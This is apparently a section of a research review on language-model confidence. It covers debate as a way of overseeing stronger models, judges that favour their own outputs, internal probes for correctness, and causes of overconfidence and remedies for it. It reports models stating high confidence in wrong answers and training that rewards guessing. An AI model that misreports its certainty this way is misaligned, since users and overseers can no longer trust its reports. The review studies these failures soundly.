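In a debate with assigned sides, each debater tries to expose the other's mistakes, which may give the judge help that an ordinary judge lacks. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helps, using questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the story.

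The comparison was *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. The researchers had that model argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed it would score 50%.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The human judges were underconfident after debates, but better calibrated than after consultancy. When the researchers kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges got 94% of those right.

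In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to more tasks, and debate again beat consultancy. They caution, however, that an adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to beat. When debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered directly, as Carro, Mester and colleagues recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Debate could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. The large gains in the story experiment may therefore come mostly from facts the judge had no other way to learn.

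### Accuracy and confidence after hearing both sides

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. The judge chose a statement and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 both before and after reading the debate. The last two columns show confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

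| Judge | Accuracy, before → after | Confidence, before → after | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 86.0 → 84.7 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.5 → 89.8 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 94.6 → 95.4 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 96.1 → 96.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 87.2 → 87.1 | 2.4 | −3.3 |

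Reading a debate barely changed these models' confidence, whether their accuracy rose or fell. Only GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate without becoming much less confident, which accounts for nearly all its overconfidence after the debate.

The gaps are small compared with those on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o's ECE was 39 points. The models probably knew many of these facts from training, so the questions were easier for them. The confidence ratings also may not be exact probabilities. The prompt described 0 as "not at all confident", but a pure guess between two statements has a 50% chance of being right.

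Smaller judges did much worse. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72% to 48% after the debates, although its confidence stayed above 93. It chose the true statement 68% of the time when the argument for that statement came first and 27% of the time when the argument came second. Researchers therefore need to present debates in both orders.

#### Judges that start with a false belief

In another condition, Carro and colleagues prompted judges to hold a true or false general belief about the topic, such as the false belief that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, and its confidence went from 83 to 80. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%, but its confidence was still 88 after the debate.

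The judges' confidence depended more on the planted belief than on whether the answer was correct. In panels mostly of Claude Sonnet 4 judges, confidence after the debate was about 10 points higher for answers that agreed with the planted belief, but only 3.5 points higher for correct answers. Among judges with a false belief, the AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.37, so they were usually more confident when wrong. Part of this may be role-play, since the prompt told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective, though it also told them to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

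#### Human judges

People gained more from the debates. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among those who judged alone. In a separate group of 127 people who later discussed their verdicts, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate, and average confidence rose about as much, from 56 to 66. The discussion then raised confidence to 71 without improving accuracy.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that debate also improved human judges' calibration. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. Always stating 50% would have scored 0.25, so the judges did slightly worse than that baseline before either exchange and beat it only after debate.

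#### Whether a confident tone persuades the judge

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in one side's rhetorical style moved human verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The study did not test confident tone separately, and no experiment that did had been found by October 2026. The debates in *CRAwDAD* don't show whether confidence alone persuades, because the more confident opponents may also have had better arguments. A direct test would keep a debater's arguments the same and change only how certain they sound.

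### Whether judges favor their own answers

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models can recognize text they wrote and favor it when acting as judges. Afrin and Shihab list this *self-preference* among the main problems studied in research on judge models, along with sensitivity to the order and length of answers.

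Some of a judge's preference for its own answers may be deserved, and the preference is evidence of bias only if it exceeds what the quality of the answers justifies. If a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions where exactly one of the two is right, and its own answer is right on 60, a perfect judge would pick its own answer 60 times. In the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches above Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches above its own.

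The comparison is fairer when the correct answers are known. Suppose the judge picks its own answer on 54 of the 60 questions where that answer is right (90%), and the other model's answer on 28 of the 40 where the other is right (70%). The difference looks like a 20-point bias toward its own answers.

But even this comparison can exaggerate favoritism. When a judge's own answer is wrong, the judge probably can't identify the right one, and it might accept the same mistake from any model. To separate favoritism from this inability, researchers could show the judge the same mistake in another model's answer, or keep the text fixed and change only its apparent author, as in the experiments on ownership bias. If the judge is just as likely to accept the mistake when it comes from another model, the cause is its inability to recognize the mistake.

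## Measurements inside models and theories of the cause

When a model states high confidence in a wrong answer, its internal calculations may contain no sign of the mistake, or they may contain one that doesn't affect the number it writes. If there is no sign, the model would still be overconfident even if it reported its internal state accurately. Researchers need a model's weights to look for such a sign, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models. Most of these have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest has 31 billion.

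### Finding accuracy in a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *direction* is a set of weights, one for each number in the list, that turns the list into a single score. A *linear probe* is a direction that researchers fit to labelled examples so that the score predicts something, such as whether an answer is right. The *cosine* of two directions measures how closely they align, from 1 if they point the same way, through 0 if they are perpendicular, to −1 if they are opposite.

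Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They estimated a model's success rate on each question from 50 answers, then trained a probe to predict this rate from the activations at the end of a prompt that did not mention confidence, before the model answered. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in success rate on test questions. A second probe, trained on activations from a task where the model only rated its confidence, explained up to 85% of the variation in those ratings. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer.

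Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but doesn't use it when it states its confidence. The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with this many dimensions would be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, which is ±0.017 for the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5 7B.

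Perpendicular directions can also produce closely related scores. If the matrix Σ describes how the activations vary together, the correlation between the scores from directions *w* and *v* is

$$\frac{w^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{(w^\top \Sigma\, w)(v^\top \Sigma\, v)}}$$

and this can be large even when $w^\top v = 0$.

The angle also depends on the prompt and on how researchers define the directions. Miao and Ungar also computed directions by subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values. With these directions, the cosine reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. They call this change the *reasoning contamination effect*.

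Researchers also fit a probe using an answer key, which the model doesn't have. The probe may learn that the model usually fails at a certain kind of question, without detecting anything wrong with a particular answer. So a successful probe shows that someone with the key can extract the information, but not that the model could use it unaided.

### How much information goes unreported

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found less hidden information about correctness in a larger model. He fitted a probe to the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered hard factual questions. The probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66. The model's stated confidence and token-probability confidence, combined, did about as well, so the probe added almost no information about correctness beyond what was already in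 the outputs.

At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance. Miao and Ungar's probe worked at that same point, possibly because their questions varied more in difficulty, which is easier to recognize than an error in a particular answer.

Stated confidence leaves out some of the available information. In the four non-reasoning models that Kumaran tested, token-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites earlier work in which probes reached 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance.

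Token probabilities can be badly calibrated too. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Gemma 3 4B answered 15.7% of the questions correctly, and its expected calibration error was 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.50 for token probabilities. Replacing stated confidence with token probabilities would therefore remove only about 28 points of the 78-point error. Some of the overconfidence arises when the model states its confidence, but much of it is already present in the token probabilities.

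### What stated confidence may be measuring

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated when Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence rating. They copied activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, at the line break just after the answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. To control for disruption from the swap itself, they also swapped activations between trials with the same level of confidence.

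The effect at the line break peaked around layer 26, an earlier layer than for the effect at the point where the model writes its rating. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates its answer as soon as it has written it and later retrieves that evaluation. They also found that the stored evaluation explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. Gemma 3 27B was fairly well calibrated in their main test, with an ECE of 0.12, so such an evaluation doesn't necessarily produce severe overconfidence.

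Kumaran's later study tested whether the evaluation is about correctness. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The models had not been told about this decision when they stated their confidence.

Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer, before the prompt that asked for the decision, predicted that decision with an AUROC of 0.94.

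This difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures commitment instead of correctness. If a model withholds every answer with confidence below 60%, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, even if that confidence is an estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness only at about chance, with a median of 0.49.

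He takes this as evidence of a separate component related to commitment. But a noisy estimate of correctness could give the same result if the model acted on that estimate. For example, if an answer deserves 55% but noise raises its rating to 75%, the model will show the answer because of the noise. The noise then predicts whether the model shows the answer, but not whether the answer is right. On either interpretation, stated confidence predicts which answers the model will stand by better than it predicts which are right.

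### Components that raise stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence ratings. They studied the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers in the conversation with correct ones and measured how much this changed the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. They then traced the change to connections between the model's components.

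The connections the researchers found run mostly through middle and late layers. In Qwen, the 3,000 most important connections were less than 0.6% of the total, and removing them reduced the preference for high numbers by 75% to 79% on two of the question sets. Eight of the ten most important components on one question set were also among the top ten on both of the others. They found a similar set of components in Qwen2.5 7B.

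A further test used answers other than the correct one. For example, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The table shows the average change in Qwen's preference for high numbers after each kind of replacement, measured in the raw scores it assigns to possible next tokens.

| Replacement | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.5 |
| Same meaning in other words | political leader | −8.2 |
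| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.7 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.7 |

Replacing the model's answer lowered its confidence by about the same amount whether the new answer was right, wrong or absurd. All the replacements appeared in the model's own turn, so the drop can't come from attributing the answer to someone else. The drop seems to depend on whether the answer is the one the model chose. This is consistent with the latitude experiment, where Gemma 3 12B kept its real answers far more often than planted ones.

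Zhao and colleagues identified the components using only cases where inserting the correct answer sharply lowered confidence. When they ran the same search on cases where it raised confidence, none of the top ten components matched. The models therefore also have components that respond in the opposite way. The original components explain a kind of overconfident error, but they are not the whole system that produces the rating.

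Zhao and colleagues suggest that these components may give the model a high default confidence. The outputs of some larger models look consistent with such a default. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a narrow task of matching answers to authors. DeepSeek V4 averaged 88% confidence with a standard deviation of only 5 points. Stated confidence varied much more with which model was answering than with whether the answer was correct. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Nobody has tested whether components like those in the small models cause these patterns.

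### A direction for whose turn it is

Tsui looked inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for the cause of the self-correction blind spot. He recorded the activations at the last token of an error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. The average difference gave him what he calls the *conversational-role direction*:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{model's turn}} - h_i^{\text{user's turn}}\right)$$

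Here $h_i$ is the list of activations for error *i*. Subtracting a multiple of *d* from the activations when the model processed an error in its own turn made it correct more errors. Subtracting a random direction of the same size generally had little effect. Tsui computed *d* from school maths problems, but subtracting it also increased corrections on the trivial questions and the harder maths. This suggests that the models represent whose turn a text is in separately from the text's subject, and that this representation affects whether they correct errors in the text.

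Larger changes could do harm. When Tsui increased the strength further, Llama's correction rate on the trivial questions fell from 49% to 27%.

The direction doesn't explain why adding "Wait" prompts a correction. Tsui measured how far it moved the activations towards those for a user's error, and found almost no movement in either model. Correction therefore has at least two largely separate triggers. The experiment measured only whether the models corrected errors, so it doesn't show that the direction also controls stated confidence.

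### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that the blind spot arises because errors grow as a model writes. They represent an error as a small change $\delta_0$ in the model's internal state. Each step of writing multiplies the change by a matrix $J_t$, so that after *T* steps it is

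$$\delta_T = F_T\,\delta_0, \qquad F_T = J_T \cdots J_2 J_1$$

Their theory depends on the *spectral radius* ρ of $F_T$, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Applying $F_T$ repeatedly makes every change eventually shrink toward zero if ρ is below 1, but makes changes in at least one direction grow if ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then influences the model's later predictions too strongly for the model to detect it.

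They assume that each step's state equals the previous step's state plus an update, that these updates have bounded derivatives, and that a single eigenvalue is the largest. The first assumption doesn't describe a standard language model well, because such a model adds updates from layer to layer within each token and receives information from earlier tokens through a separate mechanism, attention.

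The theory also doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. In the proof, a model's own error is a disturbance in its internal state, while a user's error is text in the prompt. In the experiment, Tsui inserted the same text in both cases, and the model hadn't generated it in either.

The theory has another problem with "Wait". Petrova and Vejsiu claim that such a word triggers correction if its relative effect on the activations, κ, satisfies

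$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

When ρ is at least 1, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word with an effect should work. The theory predicts a blind spot only in this range, where the paper concedes that the threshold is vacuous. The researchers checked the formula against "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.05/1.95 ≈ 0.026, but at that value of ρ the theory predicts no blind spot for the word to remove. The proof also derives the condition that κ must be *below* the threshold, then reverses it without adequate justification.

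The theory is best treated as an unconfirmed proposal, although the reported measurements appear to support it. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had estimated values of ρ above 1 and blind spots above 60%, while two reasoning models had values below 1 and blind spots below 10%. But any property that differs between ordinary and reasoning models would separate these four equally well. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Its main results give an average blind spot of 64.5% across the four models without any intervention, but the rates it lists for each model average 35.7%.

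### Rewards for confident wording

A correct account of the components wouldn't explain why training produced them. One possible cause is training on human preferences. Developers ask raters to choose between pairs of answers, train a *reward model* to predict those choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters often can't check the facts, so they may prefer the answer that sounds more certain.

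Even a mild preference could affect many answers. Reward models commonly set the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. If raters choose the confident version of the same answer 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the raters' preference doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, neither does this bonus.

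Zhao and colleagues cite 2024 research by Leng and colleagues as evidence that training on human preferences can increase stated overconfidence. Miao and Ungar's results are consistent with this. Without any intervention, stated confidence averaged about 88% for the post-trained versions of Qwen and Llama and was no more than 67% on any question set for the base versions. The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting averages for the base models. For base Llama on MMLU, the average is 48.5% in one table and 18.7% in another.

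Post-training also worsened token-probability calibration in experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. But post-training includes several kinds of training, and neither comparison isolates the effect of preference rewards. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing versions of a model saved after each training stage, which would help isolate that effect.

Preference rewards can't explain why base models, which have had no preference training, state poorly calibrated confidence too. They also don't explain why some post-trained models aren't overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on ConfidenceBench, and GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on intact medical questions, although Anthropic and OpenAI have both long used preference training. Any bias from this training must therefore be avoidable or reversible, but the companies don't publish enough detail to show how.

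### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess because the usual scoring of tests and training tasks rewards it. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model with a chance *p* of being right can expect

$$p - k(1-p)$$

points from answering. Now set the penalty at $k = t/(1-t)$, where *t* is a chosen threshold between 0 and 1. Answering pays when

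$$p > (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} \iff p(1-t) > (1-p)t \iff p > t$$

A 1-point penalty for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A 3-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%, and a 9-point penalty to 90%.

Most tests mark answers right or wrong, so a wrong answer scores the same as no answer and *t* is 0. Answering then raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions. If it says it doesn't know the rest, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 70 on average. Developers who choose between models by this score, or train a model to increase it, will favor guessing.

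The results of the medical test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues are consistent with this. All five models usually picked a wrong option over "Insufficient information", though this may have had other causes.

The scoring argument explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it claims to be sure, because a model that guesses and states 25% confidence gets the same score as one that states 95%. On ConfidenceBench's unknowable questions, the stronger models guessed and usually stated 25%.

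Kumaran's results suggest that rewarding guesses could also raise a model's stated confidence. This could happen if training makes the model more likely to commit to its answers and its stated confidence partly reflects that tendency. He similarly proposes that current training may reward signals that control caution and abstention without tying them closely to correctness. His experiments didn't test any training method, so this remains a conjecture.

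### Training data that rarely show corrections

Tsui attributes the self-correction blind spot to post-training examples. People who write sample answers usually submit a finished version, without the mistakes they made and fixed along the way, so a model trained on these examples sees few cases in which a writer corrects an error.

He counted words and phrases that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "Hold on", in eight sets of training examples. In five ordinary sets, the median example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large sets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts are a rough guide, because they include words with many other uses, such as "But" and "No", and because reasoning examples are much longer.

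A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and the model's average blind spot fell by 76%. More than 98% of the examples were not about maths, yet the model corrected more of the errors in its own turn on maths problems, which suggests that it learned a general habit of correction. Although the blind spot shrank, the model still reached the right answer for only 23% of the errors in its own turn on the harder maths problems.

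Whether a model corrects itself can depend strongly on the mode in which it runs, as well as on what it learned from its data. Qwen3 14B can run with or without extended reasoning, using the same weights. It reached the right answer after 84% of the errors in its own turn with extended reasoning and 12% without it. Its training must therefore have taught it to correct errors, even though it usually didn't do so without extended reasoning.

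The comparison in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* showed that more self-correction does not necessarily improve calibration. A shortage of corrections in the training data can therefore help explain why models leave errors uncorrected, but not why they state high confidence in them.

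## Trials of remedies that leave the model unchanged

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it. They can change the prompt, change what information the model is given when it rates an answer, or adjust the confidence score it gives. People who have the weights can also alter the model's activations while it runs. Researchers have tried all of these and usually report success as a lower expected calibration error (ECE).

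Lowering every confidence score by the same amount can reduce expected calibration error (ECE) without making the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Anyone with a record of graded answers can do this with a formula and almost no effort, so a more demanding remedy is useful mainly if it lowers the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones.

### Rescaling the stated number

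Suppose a user has graded 200 of a model's answers. The model stated 90% confidence in 100 of them and got 70 right. It stated 60% in the other 100 and got 40 right. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both first convert each confidence to log-odds, which gives ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number *T*. The user picks the *T* that makes the recorded outcomes most probable. Here *T* is 3, which gives log-odds of 0.73 and 0.14, or probabilities of 67.5% and 53.4%.

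Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by *a* and adds *b*. The best values here are *a* = 0.70 and *b* = −0.69:

$$0.70 \times 2.20 - 0.69 = 0.85 \;\to\; 70\% \qquad\qquad 0.70 \times 0.41 - 0.69 = -0.40 \;\to\; 40\%$$

| | Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 90%, 60% | 0.20 | 0.265 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 67.5%, 53.4% | 0.08 | 0.234 | 0.65 |
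| Platt scaling | 70%, 40% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.65 |

Temperature scaling can't correct the lower group because it divides a score's log-odds by a positive number, which leaves any score above 50% still above 50%. Platt scaling fits this record perfectly, but only because it has two adjustable numbers and the record has only two groups. The fit is therefore little evidence of how the method would do on new answers, and Afrin and Shihab's tests of judge models showed that Platt scaling can do very badly on a new task.

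If *a* is positive, neither formula changes the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. A user first has to lower any stated confidence of 100% slightly, because its log-odds are infinite.

### Asking a reviewer to find bugs

In the coding study, Kaddour and colleagues also tried a review prompt that told the agent to search for edge cases, failure modes and gaps before it estimated the chance that a patch was correct. One patch, which turned out to be wrong, was meant to fix how the book catalogue OpenLibrary handles a search identifier. It added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch, and the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that it was correct. The bug-finding reviewer found that a later function would still leave the field out of the response, and estimated 25%.

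The table compares the ordinary review with the bug-finding review. The last two rows show how far the new prompt lowered the average estimate, in percentage points.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.55 → 0.40 | 0.34 → 0.20 |
| ECE | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.37 → 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.26 |
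| AUROC | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| Drop on solved tasks | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Drop on failed tasks | 12 | 18 | 16 |

For GPT, the prompt lowered estimates about equally for good and bad patches, so rescaling the estimates could have done the same. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell two to four times as far for bad patches as for good ones. A useful review should have this effect, but neither difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09).

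The bug-finding review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one. For GPT, Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates reduced ECE to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt gave 0.30. They don't report testing the formula on separate tasks, and an ECE this low is almost automatic on the tasks used for fitting. Platt scaling always makes the average score equal to the success rate in the fitting data. Since GPT's estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones, the formula would have moved nearly all of them close to 35%.

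If someone split the 100 tasks in half at random and used the success rate in one half as the estimate for every task in the other, the two rates would differ by roughly 8 points on average through chance alone. That suggests an ECE of about 0.08 on new tasks, which is still much better than 0.30, so rescaling probably beats the prompt for GPT on tasks of the same kind.

All three models remained overconfident with the new prompt, and their Brier scores were still worse than if they had always stated their overall success rate. Faulty tests in the benchmark account for some of the remaining gap. If the agents solved the tasks with faulty tests as often as the others, the estimates from the bug-finding reviews would still be too high by about 11 points for GPT, 31 for Gemini and 8 for Claude.

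Kaddour and colleagues also report that the bug-finding prompt reduced false agreement between models. Before attempting the tasks, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of them, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When prompted to look for bugs in review, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct. But most attempts failed, so any change that lowered more estimates below 50% would have made more shared predictions correct, even if it did not help the reviewers judge individual patches.

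### Asking debaters to consider defeat

Prasad and Nguyen tried three prompt changes in debates between copies of the same model. The first told debaters to think through why they would win but also to consider explicitly why their opponent could win. The second used a published technique for reasoning from other perspectives. The third told each model that its opponent was a highly skilled debater, although the opponent was only another copy of the same model.

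| | Opening bet | Closing bet | Rise | Closing bet minus 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 64.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 | 25.2 |
| Consider losing | 67.0 | 70.1 | 3.05 | 20.1 |
| Change of perspective | 71.0 | 76.7 | 5.7 | 26.7 |
| Supposedly stronger opponent | 63.9 | 70.6 | 6.7 | 20.6 |

All three prompts reduced the rise in bets, but a smaller rise does not necessarily mean less overconfidence. The perspective prompt halved the rise mainly because the models started 7 points higher, and they finished slightly more overconfident than with no remedy. o3-mini's bets, for example, started at 82.5 and rose by less than 2 points. Asking the models to consider defeat lowered their closing bets, but by only 5 of the 25 points by which they were too high.

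The models also differed widely in the consider-losing debates, where bets rose by 3 points on average. Four of the ten raised their bets by more than 6 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lowered its bets by almost 7.

A model that accepted that its opponent was highly skilled should have put its own chance of winning below 50%, but the models' opening bets barely differed from those with no remedy. Telling the models that their chance was exactly 50% had brought the opening bets to 50.0. The models seem to have used a probability stated in the prompt, but not to have worked one out from a description of the opponent. The 50% statement therefore has limited practical value, since a user who already knows the right probability doesn't need to ask the model for it.

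Prasad and Nguyen don't report, for any of these prompts, whether models won more often when they bet more. Measuring that would require reliable verdicts, which their AI judges did not provide.

### Presenting the answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a remedy for overconfidence in answers that appear in a model's own turn. The user copies the answer into a new message and asks how likely it is to be right. The table shows averages for the six open models they tested on MMLU.

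| | ECE, model's own answer | ECE, user's answer | Brier score, model's own answer | Brier score, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.297 | 0.208 |
| Stated percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.547 | 0.352 |
| Verbal scale | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.433 | 0.181 |

GPT-5.2 improved less. Its ECE fell by 8 to 11 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

Most of the average improvement seems to come from simply lowering confidence. Confidence stated as a percentage fell by 18.1 points, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 17.9. On the verbal scale, confidence fell by 26.8 points and ECE by 26.1. With P(True), confidence fell by 15.8 points but ECE by only 9.8, so some of that reduction was unnecessary or went too far.

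The test also favored any remedy that lowers confidence, because the researchers asked about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong. A model that gave every option 25% would have had an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875, which is better than two of the three averages after the change. In normal use, a model rates only the answer it chose. If it states 85% confidence and is right 80% of the time, lowering its confidence by 18 points would leave it underconfident by 13 points.

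Two results suggest the remedy can still be useful. ECE also fell, by 6 to 18 points on average, on the three question sets without listed options. On the verbal scale, both Qwen3 models had Brier scores of about 0.06 when the answers were presented as the user's, which requires ratings that separate right options from wrong ones well. The paper reports no AUROC, though, so it doesn't show whether the change created this separation or only corrected the level of ratings that already had it.

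### Asking for confidence before the answer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, propose Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE), which asks a model for only a confidence score on each question, then gets the answer with a separate prompt. The answer can't sway the score because the model hasn't given one yet. The researchers tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on a range of questions, and tested AFCE on MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

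Xu and colleagues report that AFCE significantly reduced overconfidence and made confidence scores vary with difficulty more like people's do. Lower scores on harder questions can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because a model gets more of those questions wrong.

A confidence score given before the model answers can only predict how often the model gets similar questions right, so it can't reflect a mistake in the answer that follows. This may matter on hard factual questions, where Kumaran's probe of Gemma 4 31B worked clearly better after the model had answered than before.

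The coding study does not support asking for estimates before the work as a general remedy. All three models' early estimates were far too high, and Gemini 3 Pro's were 22 points worse than those made after the work. The study is only loosely comparable to AFCE, because a separate agent made both estimates and so had no earlier answer of its own to see.

#### Combining early and late estimates

Kaddour and colleagues also combined the estimates made before and after the work. The results show that calibration and discrimination can move in opposite directions. For each model, the first column is ECE and the second is AUROC.

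| | GPT, ECE | GPT, AUROC | Gemini, ECE | Gemini, AUROC | Claude, ECE | Claude, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the work only | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Lower of the two | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Higher of the two | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

Taking the lower estimate improved calibration but left discrimination almost unchanged. For GPT and Claude, taking the higher estimate gave the best AUROC of any method in the study but the worst calibration. A user who looked only at ECE would reject the higher estimate, even though rescaling could correct the overall level of confidence and keep the better ranking. There were at most 35 successes, so the gain in AUROC could be chance, especially as this method was the best of several tried on the same tasks.

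### Adding "Wait"

Tsui found that adding "Wait" after an error in the model's own turn reduced the self-correction blind spot by an average of 89.3% across the 14 open models he tested. The table shows how often the models then reached the right answer.

| | Own error | Own error, then "Wait" | Own error, then "But" | Own error, then "However" | User's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% | 96% | 92% | 90% | 91% |
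| School maths | 18% | 80% | 61% | 60% | 88% |
| Harder maths | 20% | 50% | 43% | 44% | 62% |

Adding the word "Wait" gave some models nearly all the benefit of extended reasoning. With "Wait" and no extended reasoning, Qwen3 14B reached the right answer after 87% of its own errors, slightly more than with extended reasoning. For Qwen3 32B, "Wait" raised the rate from 5% to 79%, compared with 89% for extended reasoning.

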